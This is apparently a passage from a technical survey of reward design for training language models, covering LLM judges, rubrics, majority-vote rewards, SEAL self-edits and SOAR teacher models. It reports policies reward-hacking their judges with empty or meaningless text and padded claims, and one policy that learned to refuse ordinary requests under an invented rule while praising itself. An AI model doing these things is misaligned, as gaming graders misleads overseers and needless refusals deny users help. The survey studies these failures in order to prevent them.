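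Reference answers raised the trained judge's accuracy from 81% to 92% but hardly changed the policy's final score. This is encouraging for problems without known answers, although the judge's training data still needs labels, which GPT-OSS-120B provided here.

### Models that judge themselves

The 1.7-billion-parameter judge in the table was the same model as the policy, so its 3.6-point gain is a form of self-improvement. Self-judging also worked for everyday requests. A policy trained on its own pairwise judgments won 49.2% of comparisons on AlpacaEval, a chat benchmark, compared with 47.2% for one trained with the Skywork reward model, though GPT-4o graded those comparisons. But self-judging isn't reliable. Qwen3 8B got worse when it judged itself in the cheap-verifier study, and a model is likely to accept mistakes that come from its own misunderstandings.

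A policy can also grade itself without writing any verdicts, if the trainer treats the most common answer in a group as correct. Most of the rewards can be right even when that answer is usually wrong. Gupta and Joshi cite a run in which, at the start, the most common answer was right only 37% of the time, but 92% of the rewards were right. For example, if 64 rollouts are all wrong and the most common answer appears four times, the trainer wrongly rewards those four but correctly gives the other 60 nothing.

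The protection disappears as the policy becomes more consistent, because a wrong majority then includes most of the group. In one run, the share of correct rewards fell from about 80% to 48% within 260 steps while the average reward kept rising. In one study that used full-sized training sets, every reward of this kind eventually collapsed, the most stable ones by about 1,000 steps. Some outside information can prevent this. In another study, labels for 20% of the problems were enough when the researchers picked the problems carefully, but not when they picked them at random.

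### What rubrics make gradable

A rubric replaces one vague question about quality with several specific ones. A judge can check whether a medical response identifies the symptoms that need urgent care, or whether a research report gives the sample size and addresses a particular objection. For instruction following, it can check each requirement in the request separately. None of these tasks has a single correct answer. Developers can see what is being rewarded by reading the criteria, which they can't do from a reward model's score.

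Giving a judge checklists can matter more for training than the judge's accuracy. Gupta and Joshi describe a judge with checklists that scored lower than specialized reward models on a standard benchmark but trained better policies.

Writing a rubric is a fixed cost for each prompt. Language models can write the rubrics, but the quality depends on the information they are given. In another study that Gupta and Joshi cite, policies scored 35.9 on HealthBench, a medical benchmark, when the rubric writer had seen reference answers, and 32.0 when it hadn't.

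*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) points out that when criteria are added up, a response can make up for missing a critical criterion by meeting easier ones. Suppose a medical rubric gives 5 points for mentioning a dangerous drug interaction and 2 points each for five minor qualities. A response with all five minor qualities but no warning gets $10/15=0.67$, while one with the warning and only two minor qualities gets $9/15=0.60$. One alternative is to group criteria so that a response earns credit for a group only if it meets every criterion in it.

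### Misread criteria and missing criteria

A rubric reward can go wrong because the judge misreads a criterion or because the rubric leaves out something important. In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) measured the two faults separately. They trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on about 12,500 medical and 19,800 science prompts, using either a weak judge, GPT-4o-mini, or a strong one, GPT-OSS-120B. A panel of three frontier models graded the results. The panel isn't perfect, but it agreed with human graders about as well as human graders usually agree with each other.

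The table compares the judges with the panel's majority before training. Its percentages are shares of all verdicts.

| Judge | Subject | Wrongly credited | Wrongly refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-120B | Medicine | 4.8% | 3.2% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | Science | 5.5% | 2.4% |
| GPT-4o-mini | Medicine | 10.3% | 6.8% |
| GPT-4o-mini | Science | 19.8% | 4.4% |

To test whether the policy was exploiting these mistakes, Mahmoud and colleagues checked every 25 steps what share of the criteria the judge had just begun to credit were rejected by all three panel members. With the weak judge, this share rose from 39% to 65% in medicine and from 63% to 75% in science. With the strong judge, it stayed between 15% and 28% and didn't rise. The medical policy trained with the weak judge peaked on HealthBench at step 200 and had lost a quarter of its gain by step 450, while the one trained with the strong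 judge was still improving at the end.

There were three kinds of misreading, in roughly equal numbers. A judge might give credit for a multi-part criterion when the response met only some parts, credit the response with something it didn't say, or accept a related point in place of the required one. The strong judge made the same kinds of mistake in about the same proportions, but only about a seventh as many.

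A stronger judge didn't make up for what the rubrics left out. Judges using the rubric preferred the trained policy, but Gupta and Joshi report that judges without it preferred the original model on 78.4% of prompts. Training had made the responses more complete, but less accurate, concise and relevant. Mahmoud and colleagues suggest a reason, though their evidence is only correlational. Most criteria reward a response for containing something, so a longer response with more claims meets more of them, and the rubric may not deduct points for the false claims it adds.

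Running a panel of frontier models throughout training is expensive, so the researchers also developed a check that needs no outside judge. The policy writes responses with the rubric in its prompt, and the check measures how much the probability it assigns to those responses falls when the rubric is removed. This difference shrinks as the policy learns to do what the rubric asks unprompted. The check followed the panel's scores closely in all four main runs, with correlations of 0.91 to 0.97. Under the weak judge, it stopped improving at about the same time as the panel's scores, while the training reward kept rising. It can't detect anything that the rubric leaves out.

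### Policies that fool their judges

Language-model judges tend to accept too much, and a policy can easily trigger some of these errors repeatedly. Gupta and Joshi cite tests in which researchers submitted responses with no real content. Llama-3-70B accepted 80.6% of them on average, Qwen2.5-72B 66.8% and GPT-4o 14.6%. In one training run, 94% of the policy's outputs became the same empty phrase. In another experiment, 5 of 10 runs on mathematics problems collapsed, mostly because the policy had learned to write nothing.

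Fine-tuning a judge for accuracy can make it easier to exploit. After Huang and colleagues fine-tuned their 1.5-billion-parameter reasoning judge, it recognized 62% of the correct answers that rules had rejected, up from 49%. But after about 450 steps of training with this judge, the policy began producing meaningless text that the judge accepted, so the reward rose sharply while accuracy collapsed. When they instead used a 3-billion-parameter xVerify model, which gives its verdict without reasoning, the reward stayed within 0.004 of GPT-4o's grades throughout training. They suggest that a judge's reasoning gives the policy something to manipulate. For comparing an answer with a reference, a judge that gives direct verdicts therefore seems to be safer and to need less compute.

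Grading without a reference is harder to protect from reward hacking. Liu, Yu and colleagues trained policies with judges that gave direct grades, and used GPT-OSS-120B as the standard of quality. Every policy eventually earned nearly the top grade from its own judge while its grade from GPT-OSS-120B fell. Using larger judges, up to 14 billion parameters, only delayed this. Neither a KL penalty nor giving the judge rubrics written by GPT-OSS-120B prevented it.

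Policies trained with reasoning judges also earned high grades from GPT-OSS-120B, but those grades did not show that the judges had solved the problem. The researchers inspected 100 responses from one policy, an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, and found that it had learned to refuse ordinary requests, invent a rule that justified the refusal, and praise its own response. All 100 responses did this. The policy also scored 89.6% on the creative-writing part of Arena-Hard, a benchmark graded by GPT-4.1. GPT-OSS-120B still gave high grades after the researchers rewrote its instructions to target the trick.

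The trick may have worked on GPT-OSS-120B because the smaller judges had learned to reason from its examples and so shared its weaknesses. Policies trained against reasoning judges that hadn't seen those examples got undeserved high grades only from their own judge. A high grade from a stronger model is therefore weak evidence of quality if the training judge learned from that model, and people need to read some of the outputs as well.

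### Making judges harder to fool

One remedy is to train the judge on the responses that fooled it. Gupta and Joshi report that this cut the average number of false positives during training from 655 to 42 over ten runs, and prevented all eight collapses seen on two datasets. A new search still found responses that the retrained judges wrongly accepted 9% to 31% of the time. Adding more judges may help less than expected, because they often make the same mistakes. By one estimate, a panel of nine frontier judges provides only as much information as two independent ones.

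Other remedies change the rubric. *Rubric Dropout* randomly leaves out some criteria at each step, so the policy can't keep optimizing for exactly the same list. *RubricArmor* (2026) repairs faulty rubrics before training starts and presents this as an addition to such methods, not a replacement.

Developers can also watch for when a policy starts to exploit its judge. In *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026) built a test environment for this by giving judges known biases. Gupta and Joshi report that policies began exploiting six of the eight biases after 68 to 478 steps and never exploited the other two. A language-model agent that read the training logs but was not told about the biases flagged all six runs in which exploitation occurred.

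## Fine-tuning and testing a model to compute one reward: SEAL

A judge can grade a text's clarity and accuracy, but it can't measure how much a model would learn by training on it. The direct way to measure that is to train a model on the text and then test the model. SEAL, which Zweiger and colleagues at MIT presented at NeurIPS 2025, uses the test result as a reward. The policy reads a passage and writes training text about it, called a self-edit.

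### Two nested loops

Each reward takes five steps:

1. Take a context $C$, such as a passage, and a test $\tau$, such as a set of questions with reference answers.
2. Let the policy, with weights $\theta$, read $C$ and write a self-edit.
3. Fine-tune a copy of the policy on the self-edit, which gives new weights $\theta'$.
4. Have the copy take the test $\tau$ without access to the passage.
5. Grade the answers, record the reward and discard the copy.

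Steps 3 to 5 are the inner loop. The outer loop collects many such rewards and updates the policy so that it writes more self-edits like the successful ones. In its general form, the reward is binary:

$$r=\begin{cases}1 & \text{if training on the self-edit improves the model's result on }\tau\\ 0 & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

In the main experiment, the prompt asks for a list of implications of the passage. For example, if a passage states that a bridge opened in 1932 after nine years of work, one implication is that work began in 1923, which the copy might need to answer a later question. The trainer treats each line of the list as a separate training example and adds the original passage. It then fine-tunes the copy with LoRA for ten passes through the text.

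For this experiment, Zweiger and colleagues used a stricter version of the reward. The policy wrote five self-edits for each passage, and only the one with the highest test score received a reward of 1.

### Why old rewards go stale

Unlike a verifier's reward for a given answer, the SEAL reward for a given self-edit can change as the policy changes, because the model trained on the self-edit is a copy of the policy. Suppose training on a self-edit raises the copy's score from 2 correct answers out of 5 to 4, which earns a reward of 1. Later updates might teach the policy some of the same facts, so that it answers 4 questions correctly without the self-edit. If training on the self-edit then leaves the score at 4, the correct reward is 0 and the stored reward of 1 is out of date.

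Systems that reuse slightly old rollouts can correct for the change in their probability under the current policy. That correction can't update a SEAL reward, which depends on the model's weights, so finding the new value takes another training run. Zweiger and colleagues therefore sample self-edits from the current policy and compute each reward with the current weights.

The dependence on the weights also adds a term to the policy gradient. If $r(y,\theta)$ is the reward for self-edit $y$ at weights $\theta$, then

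$$\nabla_\theta J(\theta)=\mathbb{E}\big[\,r(y,\theta)\,\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y\mid C)+\nabla_\theta r(y,\theta)\,\big]$$

The first term makes successful self-edits more likely, as in ordinary reinforcement learning. The second term accounts for the effect of the policy's weights on how much the copy learns from a given text. It is zero for a reward that depends only on the prompt and response. SEAL's reward isn't differentiable, so its trainer treats the reward as fixed and drops the second term. Training therefore aims to improve the text the policy writes, rather than how much the copy learns from a given text.

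### Keeping the best samples

Zweiger and colleagues first tried PPO and GRPO but found training unstable. Noise in the reward may have contributed, since GRPO can turn a small chance difference in reward between rollouts into a large advantage. They switched to ReST-EM, a simpler method that samples self-edits, keeps those with a reward of 1 and fine-tunes the policy on them.

This is still a form of reinforcement learning, because with rewards of 0 and 1 the plain policy gradient reduces to supervised fine-tuning on the successes. Unlike GRPO, the method never directly makes a poor self-edit less likely, and it does not account for how much better the winning self-edit was.

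SEAL keeps the best of five self-edits for each passage, so every passage supplies one training example and no group drops out as degenerate. But when the five self-edits are equally good, SEAL still picks one, and the policy learns to imitate it even though it is no better than the others.

### Results on reading passages

SQuAD is a collection of Wikipedia passages with questions written by crowdworkers. Zweiger and colleagues chose it because Qwen2.5-7B can understand the passages but can't reliably answer the questions without them. They trained this model for two rounds of 50 passages each, then tested it on 974 questions about 200 other passages.

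The table gives the percentage of questions answered correctly without the passage. In the first column, the model learns one passage at a time. In the others, it learns all the passages in a single training run, with five self-edits for each passage in the 200-passage tests. The revised results come from a later version of the paper. *Knowledge is Not Enough* (Tang, Wang and Zhang, 2026) reports them as baselines.

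| Training text | One passage | 200 passages, first version | 200 passages, revised | 2,067 passages, revised |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 32.7 | 32.7 | 32.7 | 29.0 |
| Passage only | 33.5 | 32.2 | 36.0 | 31.2 |
| Passage and untrained policy's text | 39.7 | 41.0 | 50.6 | 43.4 |
| Passage and GPT-4.1's text | 46.3 | 39.4 | 59.4 | 49.2 |
| Passage and SEAL's text | 47.0 | 43.8 | 58.2 | 46.4 |

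Fine-tuning on one passage alone barely raised accuracy. Adding implications written by the untrained policy raised it by about 6 points, and training the policy with reinforcement learning added another 7. SEAL's text also beat the untrained policy's in every test with many passages, by 3 to 8 points. Comparing the two gives the best evidence that training on the reward improved the policy, because the same model wrote both sets of text, before and after reinforcement learning.

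The comparison with GPT-4.1 is less favorable to SEAL than it first appeared. With one passage, SEAL led by 0.7 points, or about seven of the 974 questions. The first version of the paper also had SEAL ahead with 200 passages, but the revised results put GPT-4.1 ahead with both 200 and 2,067. The revised tests updated all the model's weights instead of using LoRA, which may explain some of the change. A 7-billion-parameter model can thus learn to write training text about as useful as GPT-4.1's, but not reliably better.

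A change of prompt had as large an effect as reinforcement learning. Zweiger and colleagues tried five prompts, with these results for one passage at a time:

| What the prompt asks for | Before training | After round 1 | After round 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A list of implications | 39.7 | 43.7 | 47.0 |
| A long list of implications | 49.3 | 52.4 | 51.8 |
| A very long list of implications | 45.0 | 51.5 | 52.1 |
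| Several rewritten versions | 49.4 | 55.3 | 55.6 |
| Questions and answers | 37.3 | 42.8 | 48.7 |

Adding the word "long" to the prompt raised accuracy to 49.3% without training, more than SEAL achieved with the original prompt. Some of SEAL's gain may therefore come from writing more. In one example in the paper, the self-edits became much more detailed from round to round. Length can't explain the whole gain, though, because "very long" did worse than "long" before training. Reinforcement learning also raised accuracy with every prompt, by 2.5 to 11.4 points after two rounds. It is therefore worth trying several prompts before starting thousands of training runs.

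### Results on puzzles

The other experiment used ARC, a set of puzzles that require inferring a rule from a few pairs of grids and applying it to a new grid. Here the self-edit contains only settings for fine-tuning on the puzzle's own examples, with no training text. The policy chooses which of four kinds of altered examples to add, such as rotated or resized grids. It also chooses the learning rate, the number of passes through the data, and whether the model learns to predict every token or only the answers.

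Zweiger and colleagues trained Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct on 11 puzzles, with 15 self-edits for each. They tested it on 8 others, with 5 self-edits each, so the results come from 40 attempts. The number of attempts that led to a correct solution rose from 8 (20%) before reinforcement learning to 29 (72.5%) afterward. The model solved none of the puzzles when it saw only the examples, without fine-tuning.

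The researchers selected ARC puzzles that this small model could solve after fine-tuning with good settings, which makes them atypical of ARC. A single configuration chosen by people solved all eight test puzzles, so the policy could do well by finding one good configuration and repeating it. The jump from 20% to 72.5% is good evidence that the reward can teach a policy to choose sensible training settings, but much weaker evidence that the policy tailors them to each puzzle.

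### What one reward costs

In one round on SQuAD, the policy wrote 5 self-edits for each of 50 passages. The trainer ran the inner loop three times for each self-edit, each time with a different random seed, the number that fixes the random choices in training, such as the order of the examples. The round took $50\times5\times3=750$ training runs and about 6 hours on two H100 processors, or about 43,200 GPU-seconds.

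| Result | Training runs | GPU-seconds |
|---|---|---|
| One test score | 1 | 58 |
| Average score for one self-edit | 3 | 173 |
| One self-edit kept for training the policy | 15 | 864 |
| One full round, with 50 self-edits kept | 750 | 43,200 |

The policy thus receives one new training example for every 14 minutes of GPU time. A preference reward model could score thousands of rollouts in that time. Runs in the puzzle experiment took a similar amount of GPU time, at most 44 to 65 seconds each, although the model had only about a seventh as many parameters. The 165 runs took up most of 2 to 3 hours on one GPU. To keep the time down, the researchers had to limit both the number of samples and the number of training steps in each run.

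Arithmetic takes up very little of the 58 GPU-seconds. If a passage and its self-edit total 1,000 tokens, ten passes of LoRA training on a 7-billion-parameter model take about $2.8\times10^{14}$ operations. A processor that sustains $4\times10^{14}$ operations a second would finish in 0.7 seconds. The rest of the time probably goes to generating text and answers, preparing each new copy, and training on batches too small to keep the processor busy. Better engineering might therefore greatly reduce the GPU time this reward takes without changing what it measures.

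### Noise in the test score

Each passage has about five questions, so a single answer can change a copy's score by 20 points. The score also varies between training runs on the same text. Because of this noise, the highest of five scores tends to be high partly by luck.

If all five self-edits are equally good and a copy has an independent 40% chance of answering each question correctly, the standard deviation of one score is $\sqrt{0.4\times0.6/5}$, or about 22 points. The highest of five scores is on average about 1.16 standard deviations above the mean, so the winner would appear about 25 points better than it is. Averaging three runs reduces this error to about 15 points. In practice some questions are easy and others hard, so the noise is probably smaller, but it is still large compared with the differences that training has to detect.

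Averaging over three seeds triples the computing and reduces the noise from training by only about 42%. It also can't correct for a test that covers the wrong facts, because all three copies answer the same five questions. More questions per passage would help with that and add little computing, since a copy can answer many questions after a single training run, but someone has to write them.

SEAL can still learn from noisy choices because its updates combine many passages. If more detailed self-edits win slightly more often than chance, the 50 winners will be more detailed on average, while features that were selected by luck will tend to cancel out. Two rounds supply only 100 examples, which limits how subtle a pattern the policy can learn.

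### The grader inside the reward

The inner loop still needs a way to check whether each answer is correct. On SQuAD, GPT-4.1 compares the copy's answer with a reference answer and replies "yes" or "no", about 3,750 times per round. SEAL's reward is computed from these verdicts, so GPT-4.1's grading mistakes carry over to it.

One wrong verdict changes the score of a training run by 20 points and the average of three runs by about 7. Random mistakes only add noise, but a consistent one could reinforce bad self-edits. For example, GPT-4.1 is instructed to accept an answer with extra information if it contains the reference answer and doesn't contradict it. A self-edit that trained the copy to give long answers containing several facts might score higher without teaching it any more of the passage. The policy can exploit the grader only through the copy's answers, which is harder than exploiting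 a judge directly. The puzzles avoid the problem because a program can compare the copy's grid with the correct one.

### What the reward can measure, and what it needs

SEAL's reward measures how useful a text is to learn from, which is hard to judge by reading it. Before reinforcement learning, the prompt for questions and answers gave the lowest accuracy of the five prompts, even though the test was made of questions. Text from GPT-4.1, a far stronger writer than Qwen2.5-7B, was no more useful for learning a single passage than SEAL's.

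The measurement applies to one model, one training procedure and one test. The policy doesn't see the questions while it writes, so it can't copy out the answers. But over many passages it can learn which kinds of facts SQuAD's questions cover, and favor those.

SEAL's reward needs a test for every passage used in training, though the trained policy can write self-edits for new passages without one. SQuAD supplies questions and reference answers, but most documents come with neither, so SEAL can't train on an arbitrary collection of text. Zweiger and colleagues suggest letting the model write its own questions while it can still see the passage. That would remove the need for human-written tests, but the questions used to compute the reward may be wrong or too easy.

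In VentureBeat's *Self improving language models are becoming reality with MIT's updated SEAL*, co-author Jyo Pari argues that the method can work for any task whose reward a computer can calculate. Pari also reports that larger models wrote more useful self-edits, but the team had not yet tested whether a trained policy carries over to entirely new subjects or other kinds of model.

### Forgetting

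During reinforcement learning, each copy of the model learns one passage, answers questions about it and is then discarded, so a self-edit loses no reward for damaging the copy's other knowledge. That damage matters if someone wants to keep the updated model and teach it more passages.

Zweiger and colleagues tested this by updating a model's weights on eight passages in sequence, with a new self-edit for each. After each update, they retested the model on the earlier passages. Its accuracy on these declined gradually as the updates accumulated but didn't collapse completely.

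The SEAL paper suggests lowering the reward when the model gets worse on earlier tasks. This would require more testing for each reward but no extra training run. Pari told VentureBeat that reinforcement learning seems to cause less forgetting than supervised fine-tuning, but this doesn't solve SEAL's forgetting problem because its inner loop currently uses supervised fine-tuning.

### An attempt to repeat the result

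*Search over Self-Edit Strategies for LLM Adaptation* (Cheong, Cong and colleagues, 2026), the closest study to a replication, found much weaker gains. It used the same 200 test passages but a newer model, Qwen3-8B, and trained each copy on the self-edit without the original passage. Over four rounds, accuracy rose from 20.3% to 27.4% with the implications prompt but fell from 50.3% to 40.7% with the rewriting prompt, which had given the best results in the SEAL paper. The 95% intervals extend about 3 points either way, so the fall is too large to be noise from the test questions.

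Several differences could explain it. Qwen3-8B had already gone through extensive reinforcement learning, and Cheong and colleagues kept training settings chosen for an older model. They also used a different grader, Claude Haiku 4.5, and kept the two best self-edits for each passage instead of one. Leaving the original passage out of the training text may matter most, because a copy that trains only on rewritten text can't learn a fact that the rewriting leaves out. The self-edits also got shorter as accuracy fell. Cheong and colleagues suspect that selection favored short, safe rewrites with fewer errors, which gradually taught the policy to leave out more.

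They also divided their training runs differently, sampling 15 self-edits per passage and training one copy of the model on each, where Zweiger and colleagues sampled 5 and trained three copies on each. Both designs take 750 training runs per round. Sampling more self-edits raises the chance of finding a good one, but also the chance that one wins because of a lucky training run.

Cheong and colleagues mainly wanted to let the model write its own instructions for self-edits, including the training settings. When the model had a record of earlier successes and failures, accuracy started at 4.4%, mostly because it chose a learning rate that was far too high. Accuracy recovered to 45.1% by the second round, then fell to 36.5%. By the end, the instructions the model proposed within a round were nearly identical to each other. Without the record, accuracy stayed between 26% and 29%. Neither version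 did better than the original rewriting prompt with no reinforcement learning.

### More text instead of better text

*SPA* (Tang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tests whether SEAL's advantage lasts when the model trains on much more text. Its method repeatedly applies seven fixed prompts to each passage, without reinforcement learning. The prompts are requests for text such as a case study, a discussion between two readers or a teacher's explanation.

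The comparison of SEAL with SPA used the same 200 SQuAD passages and model as Zweiger and colleagues. SEAL was ahead when each passage had only a few texts, but SPA overtook it at around 27 texts per passage. The experiments then went up to about 3,200 texts per passage, or 120 million tokens in total.

| Source of training text | Accuracy at 120 million tokens |
|---|---|
| SEAL | 74.2% |
| One prompt asking for rephrased text | 86.9% |
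| One prompt asking for questions and answers | 89.6% |
| SPA's seven prompts | 91.3% |

SPA scores almost the same as the original model does with the passage in its prompt (91.4%). Even a single plain prompt beat SEAL by more than 12 points. Questions and answers, the weakest format in Zweiger and colleagues' tests before training, did better here than rephrasing.

*SPA* attributes SEAL's result to a lack of variety. SEAL's generated texts for five passages compressed to about a nineteenth of their original size, compared with about a quarter for SPA's, which indicates that SEAL's contained a lot of repetition. SEAL's reward probably encourages this. It depends on how much each self-edit teaches on its own, so the policy learns to write the same successful kind of text every time. Repeating that kind of text thousands of times adds little, but the reward never measures the value of a whole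 collection.

SEAL's compute-intensive training therefore makes most sense when the model can train on only a few texts per passage. If it can train on more, a developer would probably do better to generate more varied text with an ordinary prompt.

### Successors that change where training happens

*Knowledge is Not Enough* instead trains the model to use what it has learned, with a method called PaST. PaST first fine-tunes a model on 50 passages and on text the untrained policy wrote about them. GRPO then trains that model to answer questions about the passages from memory, with GPT-4.1 grading the answers. Subtracting the weights before GRPO from the weights afterward gives a "skill vector". The developer can add this vector to another copy of the original model that has been fine-tuned on new passages.

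After two such rounds, PaST reached 56.9% on single SQuAD passages, compared with 39.7% for the same training text without the vector. The paper compares this with SEAL's 47.0%, but SEAL reached 55.6% with the rewriting prompt, so the gap between the best versions is 1.3 points rather than 9.9. Some of PaST's gain may also come from practice at answering SQuAD-style questions. PaST more clearly saves compute, because it needs one fine-tuning run per round instead of one for every reward.

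In *Agentic-TTT*, Lu and Kankanhalli (2026) treat SEAL as one of several tools and train a policy to decide when to use each. Applying SEAL to every query raised accuracy on questions about passages from 4.0% to 46.7%, but lowered it from 52.6% to 15.8% in mathematics and from 25.0% to 1.4% in programming. Across all eight subjects, accuracy was slightly lower than with no adaptation. The trained policy raised overall accuracy from 25.6% to 51.0%, although Lu and Kankanhalli had deliberately selected mostly queries that some form of adaptation could help with.

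The reward for that policy can itself require a training run. It measures the improvement over the unadapted model and subtracts a charge for extra computing:

$$R=\Delta U-\lambda\,\Delta C$$

Here $\Delta U$ is the gain in answer quality, $\Delta C$ is the added computation, and $\lambda$ is the weight given to that computation. The reward also includes a small penalty for invalid actions. Lu and Kankanhalli first taught the policy the task with supervised examples, then trained it with Dr. GRPO, the GRPO variant that omits the division. So the instability that Zweiger and colleagues saw doesn't rule out GRPO for every reward of this kind.

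This design also removes one cause of stale rewards. Policy updates go into one LoRA adapter, and each adaptation goes into a separate one on top of a frozen base model. Updating the policy therefore doesn't change the model that learns from the data, so training runs with the same data and settings remain comparable across steps.

*Language Models Can Rewrite Their Own Weights* (2026) uses *self-edit* more broadly, to mean a model's changes to its own weights. One such edit raised a 27-billion-parameter model's accuracy on unseen problems by 6.6 points. In another test, a model repaired a damaged copy of itself without training, raising the copy's accuracy across six benchmarks from 7.3% to 70.2%.

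## Rewards from training runs: student progress and research ideas

Researchers used training runs as rewards long before SEAL. Zoph and Le (2016), in *Neural Architecture Search with Reinforcement Learning*, trained a small network to write designs for image classifiers, then built and trained each classifier and used its validation accuracy to compute the reward. They tested 12,800 designs, and the survey *Neural Architecture Search* (2023) puts the compute at 800 GPUs for two weeks, or up to 21 GPU-hours per design. Others trained "teacher" policies to guide another model's training. Fan, Tian and colleagues (2018), in *Learning to Teach*, rewarded a teacher for how quickly its student reached a target accuracy, and Lewandowski, Muslimani and colleagues (2022), in *Reinforcement Teaching*, also rewarded each gain in the student's performance. Language models can now do both jobs, writing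 exercises for a student or proposing a new training method in words.

### A teacher that writes practice problems

Reinforcement learning with a verifier can't get started on problems the policy never solves, because all the rollouts in a group get the same reward. Sundaram, Quan and colleagues (2026), in *Teaching Models to Teach Themselves*, tested whether a model can get past this point by writing easier problems. Their method, SOAR, uses two copies of Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct. The teacher is the policy in the outer loop, and the student trains in the inner loop. The aim is to improve on competition mathematics problems that the model failed in all 128 attempts. The MATH collection had 719 such problems and the HARP collection had 1,428, and the researchers kept half of each set for testing.

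One outer step goes as follows:

1. The teacher writes 256 problems with answers, and the trainer divides them into four sets of 64.
2. For each set, four copies of the student train on it for 10 steps of reinforcement learning, with Math-Verify comparing their answers with the teacher's.
3. Every copy attempts the same 64 hard problems.
4. Each set receives the average gain of its four copies as its reward.
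5. The trainer updates the teacher, giving every problem the reward of its set, and returns the student to its starting weights.

If the student starts with weights $\theta$, and copy $j$ has weights $\theta'_{k,j}$ after training on set $k$, the reward is

$$R_k=\frac{1}{4}\sum_{j=1}^{4}\Big[\text{Acc}(\theta'_{k,j})-\text{Acc}(\theta)\Big]$$

where Acc is accuracy on the 64 hard problems. The teacher never sees those problems, and nothing in the loop checks whether its own answers are right.

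When the average reward over the last three steps exceeds 0.01, SOAR promotes a trained copy of the student to be the new starting student. Without promotions, the student would always go back to its original weights, and the teacher would only learn what helps a beginner. SOAR picks the set with the highest reward and, among the copies trained on it, promotes one with the median gain to reduce the risk of promoting a lucky run. Rewards drop after a promotion because the student now has to improve on a higher starting accuracy. In one HARP run, the reward rose until a promotion at about step 27, fell, and rose again until another at about step 86. No run had more than four promotions.

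The reward is very coarse. One problem out of 64 is worth 0.0156, so an average gain of less than one problem is enough for a promotion. The untrained model solves about 0.3% of the hard MATH problems per attempt, or about 0.2 problems out of 64. Many differences between sets must therefore depend on whether a copy happened to solve one more problem. *GASP* (2026), which trains a similar teacher for programming, criticizes SOAR's reward as potentially sparse or noisy when the target problems are extremely hard. Averaging helps, since each promotion depends on 48 student runs, but those runs also make the method compute-intensive.

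### Comparing SOAR with cheaper training

To test the teacher's work, Sundaram and colleagues collected the sets that had led to promotions, 128 to 256 problems per run, and trained new students on them together with the hard problems. They compared this with training on the hard problems alone and with a cheaper reward called learnability. To compute learnability, the student answers each of the teacher's problems 32 times. If it gets a share $s$ of the answers right, the problem earns

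$$r=\begin{cases}0 & \text{if } s=0\\ 1-s & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

This favors problems that the student can solve, but only rarely, and it requires no student training.

The table gives the percentage of held-out hard problems that a student solved at least once in 32 tries, with the standard deviation across training runs. No teacher trained on OlympiadBench, the third collection.

| Added to the hard problems | MATH | HARP | OlympiadBench |
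|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 9.6 ± 2.6 | 8.2 ± 1.0 | 6.9 ± 2.7 |
| Nothing, but four times as many rollouts | 12.4 ± 7.4 | – | – |
| Problems from learnability teachers | 14.1 ± 7.5 | 9.6 ± 2.1 | 9.1 ± 5.2 |
| SOAR's problems | 18.9 ± 5.3 | 12.3 ± 2.0 | 12.0 ± 3.0 |
| 128 ordinary MATH problems | 21.8 ± 0.9 | 11.9 ± 0.9 | 14.6 ± 1.4 |

The OlympiadBench result for SOAR uses problems from HARP runs; problems from MATH runs gave 10.6%. Even the untrained model solved 7.5% of the MATH problems within 32 tries, although they had been filtered to include only problems it had failed 128 times. Sundaram and colleagues explain on their project page that the filter and the test used different random seeds. A problem with a 0.26% chance of success per attempt would pass the filter 72% of the time and still be solved within 32 tries 8% of the time.

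SOAR's problems helped students more than the learnability teachers' problems did on all three collections. The results vary widely, however, and there were only three learnability teachers. Much of the variation comes from one of them, whose problems taught students almost nothing. Students of different SOAR teachers had similar learning curves, so the clearest advantage of SOAR's compute-heavy reward may be reliability.

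The learnability teachers also lost most of their variety. Sundaram and colleagues measured this with the Vendi score, which estimates how many distinct concepts a collection contains. In samples of 128 problems, the untrained teacher scored 34.9, SOAR's teachers 32.0 to 34.7 and the learnability teachers 10.8. This may be because learnability scores problems one at a time and averages the results, so a set of near-copies can score as well as a varied set. SOAR measures what a student gains from the whole set, and 64 near-copies would probably teach it less than a varied set would.

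Only about a third of SOAR's problems had correct answers, according to Claude Sonnet 4.5, compared with 55% of the learnability teachers' problems. A verifier that accepted only correct answers would therefore have rejected most of the problems that SOAR rewarded. Sundaram and colleagues conclude that a coherent question matters more than a correct answer. The evidence is indirect, because all 64 problems share one reward and the correct third may account for much of it.

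### Whether the gain was worth the compute

Each SOAR run used 32 H100 or H200 GPUs for 48 to 60 hours, or 1,536 to 1,920 GPU-hours. Over 200 outer steps, this comes to about half a GPU-hour for each student run and two GPU-hours for each reward. A separate implementation in *CompassPlay* (2026) used a similar amount per outer step (109 GPU-hours for 20 steps), but it was run only once and differed from the original method in five ways.

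An ordinary training run in the SOAR study took about 96 GPU-hours, so finding SOAR's problems took 16 to 20 times as much compute. Sundaram and colleagues argue that more compute wouldn't let direct training catch up. They cite the run with four times as many rollouts, which closed about a third of the gap on MATH, with widely varying results. They also found that training for longer eventually lowered accuracy. But they didn't give direct training as much compute as SOAR used, so the study doesn't show which method is better on an equal budget.

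Adding 128 ordinary problems from the MATH training set, with no outer loop, gave better results than SOAR on MATH and OlympiadBench and about the same on HARP. Ordinary problems don't always help as much, since 128 from HARP's own training set gave only 8.7% on HARP. Still, SOAR's extra computation makes sense only in subjects where suitable easier problems aren't available, and mathematics has plenty of them.

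Students trained on the untrained teacher's problems sometimes did as well as SOAR's students, but less consistently. A developer might get much of the benefit with less compute by sampling several problem sets from the untrained model, training a student on each and keeping the best.

### Research ideas as rollouts

*Towards Execution-Grounded Automated AI Research* (Si, Yang and colleagues, 2026) used a similar reward for training methods. The policy, Qwen3-30B, reads the code of a working training program and describes a way to improve it. Another language model turns the description into code, writing 10 versions in parallel and revising any that can't be applied to the original program. The system runs the first version that can be applied and uses the validation result as the reward. An idea whose program crashes gets 0.

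| | Post-training | Pre-training |
|---|---|---|
| Program to improve | GRPO on mathematics, 1.5-billion-parameter model | Training on web text, 124-million-parameter model |
| Reward | Highest validation accuracy | 1 divided by validation loss |
| Ideas per batch | 256 | 128 |
| GPUs per idea | 1 | 8 |
| GPUs per batch | 256 | 1,024 |
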